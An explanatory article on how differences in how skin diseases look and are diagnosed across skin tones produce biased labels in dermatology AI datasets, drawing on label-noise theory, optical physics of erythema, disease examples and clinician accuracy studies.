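# How differences in the appearance and diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones bias the labels that dermatology AI learns from

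## Skin tone, skin disease labels and the ways they can go wrong

Dermatology AI is software that assesses pictures of skin, for example by naming a disease, estimating the chance that a mole is malignant or scoring the severity of a rash. To build most of it, developers pair each image with a label, which is whatever the dataset records as the answer for that image, and train a model to predict the label from the image. The labels come from people, who can make errors because the same disease can look different on light and dark skin. A dataset has label bias when these errors are more frequent for one group or tend in a particular direction for that group.

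Eczema, also called atopic dermatitis, usually appears on light skin as itchy pink or red patches, often in the creases of the elbows and knees. On dark skin, the pigment changes the colour. *Dermatology in black skin* describes plaques that are reddish-brown, violet or grey, and the NHS's *atopic eczema* page lists purple and grey alongside red. *Follicular Atopic Dermatitis in Dark Skin* (Kozmane, Douhi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 14-year-old girl with dark skin whose itchy eruption had lasted more than ten years. Her bumps were scaly and purplish to brownish. Her doctors in Fez, Morocco, had to consider psoriasis, lichen planus and Darier's disease before diagnosing eczema with the help of her family history, a magnified view of the skin and a biopsy.

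Suppose someone had added her photograph to a dataset without the biopsy, and a clinician had labeled it "lichen planus" from the image alone. *Ethnic and Racial Disparities in Clinical Manifestations of Atopic Dermatitis* notes that eczema in patients from ethnic minorities can resemble lichen planus, so the mistake would be understandable. But a model trained on that photograph and label would learn to associate violet bumps on dark skin with the wrong disease. If the pair were in the test set, a model that correctly answered "eczema" would be scored as wrong.

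### What a classifier does with labels

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers that takes an image and returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures the gap between those probabilities and the recorded label as a single number, and training adjusts the classifier step by step to reduce the average loss. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to minimise as $R = \mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)]$, where $x$ is an image, $y$ its recorded label, $f$ the classifier and $L$ the loss, and no term represents the patient's actual disease.

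It is often missing from testing too. Developers test a model by comparing its answers with the labels on images held back from training. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, therefore distinguishes a model's risk, which is its error rate against correct labels, from its disagreement rate, which is how often it differs from labels that may be faulty. A developer whose test labels came from photographs can measure only the disagreement rate.

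How far the two drift apart depends on where the labels came from:

- A biopsy result is a pathologist's diagnosis from a piece of the skin, and usually the best available reference standard, meaning the evidence against which researchers check other labels.
- A clinic record holds the diagnosis that a doctor entered after seeing the patient.
- A photo panel is a group of clinicians who agree on a diagnosis from the photograph alone, which makes a visual consensus label.
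- An atlas caption is the disease name that a textbook or teaching website gives beneath a picture.
- A severity score is a number for how bad the disease is, often based partly on redness.
- A concept annotation marks whether a visible sign, such as scale or erythema (redness from widened blood vessels), is present.

Two measures of accuracy recur throughout the subject. Imagine a model that looks at 200 people, half of whom have eczema:

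| | Has eczema | Does not have eczema |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "eczema" | 80 | 10 |
| Model answers "not eczema" | 20 | 90 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags anyway, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. One can calculate both rates for a clinician or a set of labels too. Both depend on each person being in the correct column. If the labels had missed the same 20 cases as the model, those people would be counted in the right-hand column, as not having the disease, and the model's measured sensitivity would be 80 out of 80, or 100%.

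### Measuring skin tone

The Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to sun, from type I, which always burns and does not tan, to type VI, which never burns. Researchers widely use it as a stand-in for skin colour, commonly treating types I–II as light and V–VI as dark. Critics object that it has finer categories for lighter skin. For this reason, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) argue for another scale in fairness research in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*.

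The Monk scale has ten shades, which a rater matches to the skin by eye. It describes colour directly, without questions about sunburn. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) found substantial agreement between two raters who used the scale in person.

The individual typology angle (ITA) comes from a colour measurement:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

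Here $L^*$ is lightness from 0 to 100 and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. Skin with $L^* = 70$ and $b^* = 15$ has an angle of about 53 degrees, and skin with $L^* = 35$ and the same $b^*$ has an angle of −45 degrees. The first version of the usual cut-offs between "light" and "dark" angles was based only on measurements from people of European ancestry.

None of these scales measures race or ancestry. Skin tone is a physical property that varies across a person's body. Race is a social category that people report for themselves or that others assign to them, and ancestry is a person's descent. The three are loosely related. Among the ten people with type IV skin whom Weir and colleagues recruited, four were white, two Black, one Asian and one American Indian, and two gave another answer. The distinction matters because the causes of bad labels depend on different factors. Melanin hides redness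 whatever a patient's race, while unequal access to a dermatologist may depend on race or income at any skin tone, and inherited risk depends on ancestry. A study that records only one of these factors can easily attribute the effects of another to it.

### Three ways for a dataset to be biased

Some notation makes the possible causes easier to separate. Let $Z$ be the true condition, $X$ the image, $Y$ the label and $A$ the group, which here means skin tone. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, divide the image further, into features that the disease causes, $X_Z$, and features that come with the group, $X_A$, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. In an unbiased dataset the disease produces both the lesion and the label, and the group affects only the surrounding colour. Anyone who knows the lesion's features then gains nothing from knowing the skin colour when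 guessing the label:

$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

The equation fails if the group is also linked to the disease, to how the disease looks, or to the labelling. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) expresses each failure as an inequality between two groups, $a$ and $a^*$.

In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group's data than in another's, so $P(Z \mid a) \neq P(Z \mid a^*)$. *Dermatology in black skin* reports that Black people are seven times likelier than white people to seek care for eczema. Eczema could therefore be more common among the Black patients in a clinic's archive than in the general population.

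In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different across groups, as when eczema is pink on one patient and violet on another. Formally, $P(X_Z \mid Z, a) \neq P(X_Z \mid Z, a^*)$.

An annotation disparity means that equally ill people from different groups receive different labels. Formally, $P(Y \mid Z, a) \neq P(Y \mid Z, a^*)$, where $Y$ is the label, $Z$ is the true disease state, and $a$ and $a^*$ are the groups. Severity scores are a likely example because, according to *Efficacy and Safety of Topical and Systemic Therapies for Atopic Dermatitis*, grading by redness can make the disease seem milder than it is in patients with type V or VI skin.

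In dermatology the last two are hard to keep apart, because so many labels come from looking. An annotator who sees only the photograph has no access to $Z$ except through $X$, so that

$$P(Y \mid Z, a) = \sum_x P(Y \mid x)\,P(x \mid Z, a).$$

If eczema looks different on dark skin, the accuracy of the labels will usually differ between groups, even when the annotator treats every image alike, so that the probability $P(Y \mid x)$ of giving label $Y$ to image $x$ is the same for everyone. For example, an annotator who writes "eczema" whenever a rash is visibly red will find 90% of eczema cases in a group where 90% of them look red, but 40% in a group where 40% do.

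Jones and colleagues distinguish between fair and unfair pathways from group to label, which the inequalities cannot do. A pathway is fair if it carries information that a model should use, and unfair if the model should ignore or correct for it. Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased version of the setting where the model will be used and ask whether the pathway would still exist. Melanin would still change the colour of inflammation in an unbiased clinic, so a model should take skin tone into account when it interprets the colour of a rash. Clinicians there would not habitually underdiagnose eczema on dark skin, so a model should ignore or correct for the effect of that habit on its labels.

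Presentation disparities are sometimes avoidable. If patients with dark skin reach a dermatologist later, their photographs will show older and thicker plaques. Late referral causes this disparity, and better access would remove it. Deciding which disparities are avoidable takes medical knowledge and some ethical judgement, and the decision also affects which fairness metrics make sense.

### Why the causes can look identical

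A dataset normally contains $X$, $Y$ and perhaps $A$, but not $Z$. Imagine one with 1,000 images of light skin and 1,000 of dark skin, in which the labels mark 300 of the light-skin images and 180 of the dark-skin images as eczema. At least three histories fit:

| What happened | True cases, light / dark | Sensitivity of labels, light / dark | Labelled eczema, light / dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema is rarer in the dark-skin group (prevalence) | 300 / 180 | 100% / 100% | 300 / 180 |
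| All cases look red, but annotators demand more evidence on dark skin (annotation) | 300 / 300 | 100% / 60% | 300 / 180 |
| Annotators look for redness in everyone, and 60% of dark-skin cases show it (presentation) | 300 / 300 | 100% / 60% | 300 / 180 |

The table assumes that the labels never mark eczema where there is none. More generally, write $p_a$ for the true prevalence in group $a$, $s_a$ for the labels' sensitivity and $f_a$ for their false positive rate. Then

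$$P(Y=1 \mid a) = s_a p_a + f_a(1 - p_a).$$

The dataset gives the left-hand side of the equation, and many combinations of values on the right-hand side can produce it. The images offer some further clues, but they show how the skin looked, which doesn't settle what disease the patient had. Jones and colleagues make the general point that, for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well.

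*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in SkinCon, a dataset in which dermatologists marked visible signs on photographs. The study compared images of the same recorded disease, so a different mix of diseases in each group could not explain the result. The odds of an annotation for erythema (redness) on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. If annotators marked redness on half the light-skin images of a disease, for example, they would mark it on about 15% of the dark-skin images. The odds of an annotation for darkened patches were 6.2 times as high on dark skin as on light skin.

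Li and colleagues think poor visibility is the most likely reason for the missing redness, and that the difference in dark patches may be partly real, since inflammation leaves them more often on darker skin. Both explanations are reasonable, but the data could not confirm them. The captions used as a check came from dermatologists who had seen the same photographs and could have missed the same signs.

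### Kinds of label noise

Label noise is any disagreement between $Y$ and $Z$. The harm it causes depends heavily on what makes a label likely to be wrong.

The mildest kind is uniform noise, in which every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong. Diochnos explains why a learner can cope with it when there are two possible labels. A model disagrees with a label either because the model is wrong and the label right, or the reverse. If the model's true error rate is $\varepsilon$, its expected disagreement rate is

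$$\varepsilon(1-\eta) + (1-\varepsilon)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\varepsilon,$$

which rises with $\varepsilon$ as long as $\eta$ is below one half. With 10% of labels wrong, a model with a true error rate of 5% appears to have one of 14%, and a model at 20% appears to be at 26%. Both scores are off, but the better model still comes out ahead.

Class-dependent noise has a separate error rate for each true condition. For instance, labels might miss 20% of eczema cases and wrongly add eczema to 2% of other rashes. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines this noise as depending on nothing else about the image, so the error rate for a given condition is the same across skin tones.

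Skin tone matters when label noise is group-dependent, meaning that error rates vary by group as well as by true condition. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example in which one group's labels are all correct, while each true negative in the other group has a 70% chance of a positive label. Such noise can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose that labels miss no eczema on light skin but miss 60% of it on dark skin. Among 100 cases of eczema on dark skin, a model that detects every case agrees with 40 labels, while a model that detects none agrees with 60. Training then favours the worse model, and because skin colour is visible in the images, the model can learn to make this error only on dark skin.

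Image-dependent noise varies from one picture to the next. Annotators miss redness where it is faint, which is often on dark skin but sometimes on light skin. This leads to different average error rates across skin-tone groups, even if no annotator considered skin tone. A correction that applies one error rate to all dark-skin images will therefore overcorrect the labels where redness is clear and undercorrect those where it is faint.

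Label bias is systematic error in labels, where the rate or direction of errors differs between groups. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that models tolerate random label noise fairly well but suffer from even modest levels of systematic error. For a public collection of skin lesion images without verified outlines, they treat performance gaps between skin tones as exploratory, because label error is only one possible cause.

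### Why more images do not repair the labels

The better-known problem in dermatology AI is a shortage of images of dark skin. *Skin of Color in Pediatric Dermatology* cites an analysis of widely used online resources that found only 11.7% of images showed melanin-rich skin. A model trained on few examples of a disease on dark skin may fail to recognise it there even if every label is correct. The obvious remedy is to add images, and *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) uses artificial ones for skin cancer.

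Adding more images of dark skin reduces random error but not label bias. If annotators miss 40% of eczema cases on dark skin, ten times as many photographs labelled by the same annotators will contain about ten times as many missed cases. Training more often on the existing dark-skin images repeats their labelling errors, and an image generator trained on faulty labels can reproduce those errors in new images.

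The two problems interact. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated biased labels in mammography data and found that what the model learned depended on the size of the affected group and how easily the model could tell that group apart. But the problems need different repairs. Jones and colleagues consider resampling a sound response to an unfair prevalence disparity. For an unfair annotation disparity, they see a choice between making strong assumptions about how the labels went wrong and relabelling the data under one consistent policy.

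## How the same disease looks different on light and dark skin

The widened blood vessels that cause erythema lie in the dermis, the deeper of the skin's two main layers. Melanin, the brown pigment that gives skin most of its colour, lies above them in the epidermis. Light has to cross the epidermis twice, going in and coming out, before an observer can see the blood.

Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs blue and green light much more than red. *Hyperspectral imaging* measures these wavelengths separately, and *Investigation on the influence of the skin tone on hyperspectral imaging* gives the absorption peaks of oxygen-carrying haemoglobin as 415, 542 and 577 nanometres (violet, green and yellow-green). Melanin absorbs across the whole visible spectrum, more strongly towards the blue end and without such peaks, so it takes up much of the green light that blood would have absorbed.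 *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* (Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues, 2024) reports that more melanin flattens the spectrum of reflected light and weakens the dips that blood leaves in it.

*A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* calculates that the epidermis has an absorption coefficient for red light of 0.72 per millimetre in fair skin, 4.20 in medium skin and 8.24 in dark skin. Without scattering, the share of light that remains after a path of length $d$ is $T = e^{-\mu d}$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient. Light that crosses a 0.1 mm epidermis twice travels 0.2 mm, so about 87% of it remains in fair skin, 43% in medium skin and 19% in dark skin. Melanin absorbs an even larger share of green light.

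Now let $D_n$ be the light that the dermis would send back under healthy skin, $D_r$ the smaller amount under a rash, and $S$ the glare from the skin's surface. The observer receives $S + TD_n$ from healthy skin and $S + TD_r$ from the rash, a difference of

$$T(D_n - D_r).$$

With the values above, the same rash makes less than a quarter as much difference on dark skin as on fair skin. The eye partly adjusts to a darker surface, but the glare does not decrease along with the difference the rash makes. Often the rash is visible only as a patch somewhat darker than the skin around it, and the patch can look violet, brown or grey.

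### Measured and perceived redness

An instrument might detect redness that the eye misses, but in one study the difference it measured between rash and healthy skin varied widely among patients. Aoki, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes*, measured 44 adults with rashes at a clinic in Hollywood, Florida. An operator held a colour-measuring device against healthy skin on the inner upper arm, then against the part of the rash that looked reddest. The device's erythema (redness) index rose by an average of 29 points, from 426 on the arm to 455 in the rash, but the standard deviation of the individual changes was 50 points. If the changes were normally distributed, more than a quarter of the patients had a lower index in the rash than on the arm.

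Readings were also higher in people with darker skin. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the device may be detecting inflammation that the eye cannot see. However, the skin-tone differences they tabulate are for the arm, where there was no rash. The index there rose with melanin (correlation 0.52).

The way such an index works offers a simpler explanation. A common version, which Vasudevan and colleagues give for another device, compares the shares of red and green light that the skin reflects:

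$$\text{EI} = 100 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{R_{655}}{R_{568}}\right)$$

More blood lowers the green reflectance $R_{568}$ and raises the index. Melanin also absorbs more green light than red, so in the simple two-crossing model, going from fair to medium skin raises this version of the index by about 15 points with no change in the blood. Vasudevan and colleagues found strong correlations between melanin and redness readings in six of seven comparisons on other commercial devices. They concluded that such devices may often give higher erythema readings on dark skin for no physiological reason.

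Jordan, John and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of skin tone and cupping on erythema and thermal imaging measurements*, came closer to a controlled test. They applied the same suction to the lower backs of 35 healthy adults for five minutes and took readings with the same make of device, though on a different scale. Immediately afterward, the index had risen by an average of 3.80 in the five people with lighter skin (Monk shades 1–5) but by only 1.11 in the 30 with darker skin (shades 6–10). In the three people with the darkest skin, it fell. Jordan and colleagues think blood flow itself may have responded differently in those three. Melanin could also have hidden part of the response, and three people are too few to tell.

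A high reading on dark skin therefore does not prove inflammation, and a small rise does not rule out a substantial reaction. Aoki and colleagues had only one patient of phototype VI and seven of type V, and they did not rate how red each rash looked, so their results cannot show how large the gap is between measured and perceived redness. The gap did appear in one of Jordan and colleagues' darker-skinned participants, whose index stayed about 3.4 above its starting value for seven minutes while the redness was hard to see in photographs. An annotator who labeled those photographs "no erythema" would have missed erythema that was present, even though the label matched what the photographs showed.

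### Eczema, psoriasis and rosacea

An observer who expects red patches in the creases of the elbows and knees may overlook eczema in African patients, who often have it on the outer side of the limbs, according to Lunjani, Kerbelker and colleagues (2024), in *Phenotypes, endotypes and genotypes of atopic dermatitis and allergy*. It may also have a different form:

- **Follicular eczema** consists of bumps around the hair follicles. Wilson, Alexis and Murase (2022), in *Art of prevention*, describe them as one or two millimetres wide and commonest on the trunk and outer limbs.
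- **Papular eczema** consists of solid bumps or nodules, which sometimes merge into thick, dark plaques.
- **Lichenoid eczema** has dark, shiny, flat-topped bumps, so "lichen planus" is the likely wrong label.

The follicular form can resemble several other diseases, as it did in the girl from Fez. Papular eczema can resemble prurigo, a condition of itchy nodules. The two overlap because long-standing eczema can produce such nodules.

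Redness can be hard to see on dark skin even when it covers nearly the whole body. Wilson and colleagues show a patient with erythroderma, which is inflammation of nearly all the skin, whose dark pigment masked the redness. The inflammation was recognisable because the cheeks differed in colour from the skin around the nose, which had kept its normal colour. An annotator who saw only a close-up of one arm could not have made that comparison and might have chosen "mild" or "normal".

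Wilson and colleagues write that doctors rarely misdiagnose eczema in patients with darker skin but commonly misjudge its severity. They give no figure for this, and elsewhere in the article they warn that the variety of forms eczema takes can lead to misdiagnosis. Their remark also concerns doctors in a clinic, who can ask about itching, feel the skin for thickness and light it from the side. They can also ask the patient, "Is this red for you?" An annotator looking at a photograph can do none of this, so labels based on photographs may name the wrong disease more often than clinic diagnoses do.

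The expected sign of psoriasis is a red plaque covered with scale. On dark skin the plaque is often violet or brown, and Forsyth, Prajapati and colleagues (2025) note in *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* that the scale may be more noticeable than the colour. Aoki and colleagues warn that when the plaque is thin and has little scale, an observer may mistake active psoriasis for post-inflammatory hyperpigmentation, the dark mark that a healed rash leaves.

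Someone who treats any discoloured patch as current disease can make the opposite mistake and label healed skin "active eczema". On light skin, fading redness is a reasonable sign that a rash is settling. Dark skin is more prone to lasting colour change after inflammation, and Elhassan (2024), in *Considerations for Physicians Treating Skin of Color*, notes that the marks may persist for years. Some patches turn paler instead of darker. The device readings don't reliably distinguish pigment change from active disease, since Aoki and colleagues found a higher melanin index in the rashes themselves (690, against 611 on the arm). A patch can have both pigment change and active inflammation, and a dataset that allows only one label per patch will leave one of them out.

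To identify rosacea, an observer would look for redness across the middle of the face. Forsyth and colleagues describe masked redness and subtle darkening on skin types IV–VI, and advise looking for flushing, swelling and small visible vessels. Flushing comes and goes, so one photograph may miss it. The most likely error is a missing label, or "hyperpigmentation" in place of "rosacea". Such errors also make the low number of recorded cases on dark skin hard to interpret, because the disease could be rarer there, recognised less often, or both.

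Forsyth and colleagues list similar changes for two other conditions. The facial rash of lupus can be violet, dusky or paler than the surrounding skin, and a drug reaction can appear as dusky patches with no obvious redness. They recommend considering a biopsy for uncertain cases of lupus.

### The Lyme disease rash

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks, and its early sign is a spreading rash called erythema migrans. The red bull's-eye that people often picture is a poor guide even on light skin. According to *Lyme Disease with Erythema Migrans and Seventh Nerve Palsy*, about 80% of patients in the affected parts of the United States do not have the typical bull's-eye. On dark skin the redness may also be faint, leaving an oval patch that an observer has to recognise by its shape and spread.

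*Time to Diagnosis and Treatment of Lyme Disease by Patient Race* (Starke, Rebman and colleagues, 2023) includes photographs of the Lyme rash on Black patients. Clinicians had first diagnosed one of these rashes as an allergic reaction and another as cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the deeper skin. The patient diagnosed with cellulitis received an unsuitable antibiotic for a week before testing positive for Lyme disease. An annotator could plausibly give a photograph of the rash either of these wrong labels, and would have no blood test to correct the mistake.

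There are few pictures of the early Lyme rash on darker skin to learn from. In *Skin Tone Representation of Early Lyme Disease in Medical Education Resources*, Baffoe-Mensah, Lipoff and Forke (2026) searched the textbooks and websites that leading US medical schools recommend. Of the 47 images of the rash, three showed skin types IV–VI, and none of these was in a printed book.

### Melanoma

Redness is not the main sign of melanoma, a cancer of pigment cells. An observer used to light skin would look for an unusual or changing mole, often on skin that gets a lot of sun. In people with dark skin, Elhassan writes, melanoma tends to occur on sites with little sun exposure, including the palms and soles. Some of these sites are hard for patients to check, and they may see a doctor later. The most harmful wrong label is "benign", and an observer is more likely to choose it if they consider melanoma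 unlikely on dark skin or on a sole.

Dark skin can have a larger share of its melanomas on the palms and soles without developing more of them there than light skin does. Melanin protects against ultraviolet light. In a study of cadaver skin that Elhassan cites, Black epidermis let through about a quarter as much UVB, the shorter-wavelength ultraviolet in sunlight, as white epidermis did. If this protection prevents melanomas on exposed skin, those on the palms and soles will make up a larger share of the remaining cases, even if they occur at the same rate as in light skin.

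Pigment can also make basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, hard to recognize. Elhassan notes that on darker skin it can form dark bumps or patches that resemble a harmless mole, a melanoma or several other growths. It could therefore be mislabeled as benign or as the wrong cancer.

### Lesion contrast and the camera

Skin tone is only a rough guide to how well a lesion stands out. A pale growth can be hard to see on light skin, and a thick, scaly plaque can be obvious on dark skin. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DDI-COCO*, therefore measured contrast separately, using a set of 656 clinical photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. For each photograph, they averaged the colour of three points on the lesion and three on the healthy skin nearby, then applied a formula that web designers use to check whether text is readable:

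$$C = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

$L_1$ is the brightness of the lighter colour and $L_2$ that of the darker one. The lowest possible score is 1, when the two colours are equally bright. Hue does not affect the score, so a red patch on equally bright brown skin could score 1. The score is therefore better suited to dark growths than to rashes.

Chiu and colleagues split the images into low- and high-contrast groups at the median score. Low contrast was about equally common on light and dark skin (114 of 202 images for types I–II and 111 of 203 for types V–VI). They then tested image classifiers trained on a different collection to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The classifiers performed worse on low-contrast images, especially on dark skin. The performance gap between skin tones was large among low-contrast images and almost absent among high-contrast ones.

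After further training on images from the same set, the difference between contrast groups nearly disappeared. In one model, the area under the curve (the chance of ranking a random malignant image above a random benign one) was 0.810 for high contrast and 0.809 for low. This result comes from a small test set, the fifth of the images held out from training, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment also tested software rather than human annotators. Still, it gives a good reason to record contrast alongside skin tone, because comparing results by skin tone alone would average together lesions that are easy and hard to see.

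The camera can alter the evidence further. *Generation of skin tone and pigmented region‐modified images* describes a simple erythema index for photographs that, like the index on a handheld device, depends on the difference between the logarithms of the red and green values:

$$E = \log_{10} R - \log_{10} G$$

A longer exposure multiplies $R$ and $G$ by the same number, so their ratio stays the same, but colour balance multiplies them by different numbers and changes the ratio. If a rash removes 10% of the green light and the camera then raises green by 11%, the rash has almost the same colour value that healthy skin had before the adjustment. The adjustment also shifts any healthy skin in the picture, so an observer can still compare the two, but a close-up of only the rash has no healthy skin for comparison.

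Exposure matters because a camera stores a limited number of brightness levels. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a 10% change is 20 steps at a value of 200 but only four at a value of 40, where noise can easily hide it. Brightening an underexposed image later spreads those four steps apart but doesn't recover the detail between them. Jordan and colleagues brightened their photographs of a participant with dark skin for publication, but not for analysis. Chiu and colleagues caution that adjusting the contrast of a whole image will not necessarily fix poor contrast between lesion and skin.

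### Differences between populations

Some differences in appearance do not follow skin tone. Wilson and colleagues report that eczema in Asian patients commonly has sharp borders and prominent scale, rather like psoriasis, so "psoriasis" is a likely mislabel. Many East Asian people have fairly light skin, so a dataset that recorded only skin tone could group them with Europeans whose eczema looks quite different.

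Immune differences may be part of the explanation. Compared with European American patients, East Asian patients with eczema show more activity in Th17, an immune pathway also important in psoriasis, while some African American patients show less. Inherited risk factors differ too. Faults in the gene for filaggrin, a protein that helps maintain the skin's barrier, are a well-known risk factor for eczema in Europeans. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which white children were 2.44 times likelier than African American children to carry such a fault. Lunjani and colleagues include a South African study in which none of 69 Xhosa patients had any of the four variants tested. These findings make a biological difference plausible, but they do not show which gene or pathway produces which kind of rash, and many of the tissue studies are tiny, including one with ten Tanzanian patients.

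Prevalence also varies. At one centre that Elhassan cites, eczema accounted for 29% of skin diagnoses in Black and Asian children and 13% in white children. These shares also depend on which children came to the clinic and what other skin conditions they had. Ancestry cannot be the whole cause. Lunjani and colleagues describe more allergic disease in South African cities than in rural communities of the same ethnic and linguistic background, which points to the environment.

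Black patients may also be diagnosed at a later stage of disease than white patients. Starke and colleagues studied 1,395 people at a Lyme disease clinic in Maryland, 43 of them Black. The odds of having disease that had already spread to the nerves, heart or joints, rather than the rash alone, were 4.93 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 2.02 to 12.02). The median time to suitable treatment was 35 days for Black patients and 7 days for white patients. Even among people who had the rash, the medians were 26 days for Black patients and 4 days for white patients.

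Much larger numbers come from Gould, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in Lyme Disease Diagnosis among Medicaid and Medicare Beneficiaries*, who analysed US public insurance claims. Among children on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, the recorded rates per 100,000 person-years were:

| | White children | Black children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised disease | 138.1 | 7.8 | 17.7 |
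| Disseminated disease | 26.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The gap between Black and white children is much larger for localised disease, as one would expect if clinicians or families missed many early cases in Black children. White children may well encounter more infected ticks, but that alone should reduce both rates for Black children by about the same factor.

Missed rashes and poor access to care could each produce this pattern. *Perspectives on Lyme disease among persons of color in the United States* attributes such disparities to several causes, including bias and unequal access to treatment. In the claims data, non-white adults on Medicaid averaged 3.2 sick visits in the 30 days before diagnosis, compared with 2.7 for white adults. This favours missed rashes, because at least some of these patients were seeing clinicians who did not yet diagnose the disease. The evidence is indirect, since claims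 do not record what the skin looked like, and among people over 65 on Medicare, non-white patients averaged fewer visits than white patients (0.6 compared with 0.7).

### Biology, visibility and timing

These differences have three kinds of cause. If a better view of the same skin would remove the difference, the cause is visibility. If an earlier visit would remove it, the cause is timing or access to care. What would remain after both is biology. Most of the examples involve more than one:

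| Difference on dark skin or in another population | Biology | Visibility | Timing or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammation looks violet, brown or grey | Melanin is part of the skin | Main cause: melanin hides the red | Little role |
| Eczema is follicular, lichenoid or psoriasis-like | Probably the main cause | Little role | Long scratching can thicken the skin |
| Dark marks remain after a rash | Main cause | Hard to distinguish from active disease | Longer inflammation may leave more |
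| Rosacea is seldom diagnosed | Unknown | Probably important | Unknown |
| Lyme disease is diagnosed late | No clear role | Faint or unfamiliar rash | Probably contributes |
| A larger share of melanomas is on palms and soles | Protection from sunlight elsewhere | Sites are hard to inspect | Can explain late diagnosis, but not the site |

Elhassan reports that psoriasis plaques are often larger, thicker and scalier on darker skin. The disease may differ by skin tone, or patients with darker skin may go longer without treatment before they are seen. Clinicians may also recognise thick plaques and overlook thin ones, so that the thin ones are not recorded as psoriasis and plaques appear thicker on average than they are. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using a collection of diagnosed cases, because any overlooked plaques are either missing from it or recorded as another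 disease.

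## How clinicians' diagnoses and biopsy decisions vary with skin tone

Most of the evidence comes from studies that estimate how often clinicians miss a disease by showing them photographs with a known diagnosis and comparing their answers for light and dark skin.

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians and 270 other doctors from 39 countries. The test used 364 images of 46 diseases, most of them rashes that look inflamed. Doctors saw one image at a time, without patient history, and typed up to three diagnoses, most likely first. They could also tick a box to recommend a biopsy. An AI system then suggested a diagnosis, which they could accept or ignore. Groh and colleagues counted FST I–IV as light skin and V–VI as dark, and about a third of the images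 showed dark skin.

### Accuracy on photographs

Before seeing the AI's suggestion, dermatologists had the correct diagnosis among their three answers 38% of the time, and primary-care physicians 19%. Across all the doctors, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin. For some diseases the gap was much larger. Counting only the dermatologists' first choice, accuracy on dark skin was lower by:

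- 20 points for Lyme disease
- 19 points for pityriasis rosea, a common rash that usually clears by itself
- 18 points for atopic dermatitis (eczema)
- 10 points for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of immune cells in the skin

Of the eight diseases that made up most of the images, lichen planus was the only one that dermatologists diagnosed better on dark skin. Its classic violet colour is more common on dark skin.

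When any of a dermatologist's three answers could count as correct, no single disease showed a statistically significant gap in accuracy between skin tones. This suggests that dermatologists often thought of the right disease but ranked another above it. In those cases, a dataset that stores one diagnosis per image would record the wrong one, so gaps in first-choice accuracy are the better guide to label errors.

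The reference diagnoses were also based on appearance. Groh and colleagues took most of the images from atlases, textbooks and search engines, had three dermatologists check them by eye, and removed 66 that one reviewer considered poor or doubtful. If unusual cases on dark skin were more likely to be removed, the remaining images were easier to diagnose than cases in a clinic, and the true accuracy gap between skin tones is larger than the measured one. The true gap is smaller if the original captions were wrong more often on dark skin, because some of the doctors' apparent errors were then correct answers.

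The dermatologists' most common first answer matched the reference diagnosis for only 48% of the images, so agreement among them did not guarantee accuracy either. These dermatologists could name any disease, and a panel diagnosing photos from a short list of diseases would probably do better.

Krefting, Moelleken and colleagues (2024) found a wider gap in Germany. In *Comparison of visual diagnostic accuracy of dermatologists practicing in Germany*, they tested 129 dermatologists with photographs of 12 diseases, each shown once on light skin and once on skin of colour, a term for brown and black skin whose boundaries vary between studies. The dermatologists correctly diagnosed 72.1% of the photographs of light skin and 52.8% of those of skin of colour. The figures were 88.8% and 30.3% for psoriasis, and 60.0% and 11.5% for tinea corporis (ringworm of the body). Laboratory tests had confirmed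 the cases of ringworm and five of the other diseases, so the reference standard for these six was stronger than in Groh and colleagues' experiment.

Krefting and colleagues used only one photograph for each disease and skin group, so one unusually hard picture could produce a large gap between skin groups. Testing more dermatologists would give a more precise estimate of how hard that picture is to diagnose, but not of how hard psoriasis on dark skin is to diagnose in general. The response rate was also only about 3%.

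Krefting and colleagues also asked the dermatologists to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. From the first psoriasis photograph to the second, average certainty fell from 80 to 60, while accuracy fell from 89% to 30%. The dermatologists noticed that the second photograph was harder but underestimated how much harder. A dataset that recorded annotators' certainty would therefore flag only some of the doubtful labels.

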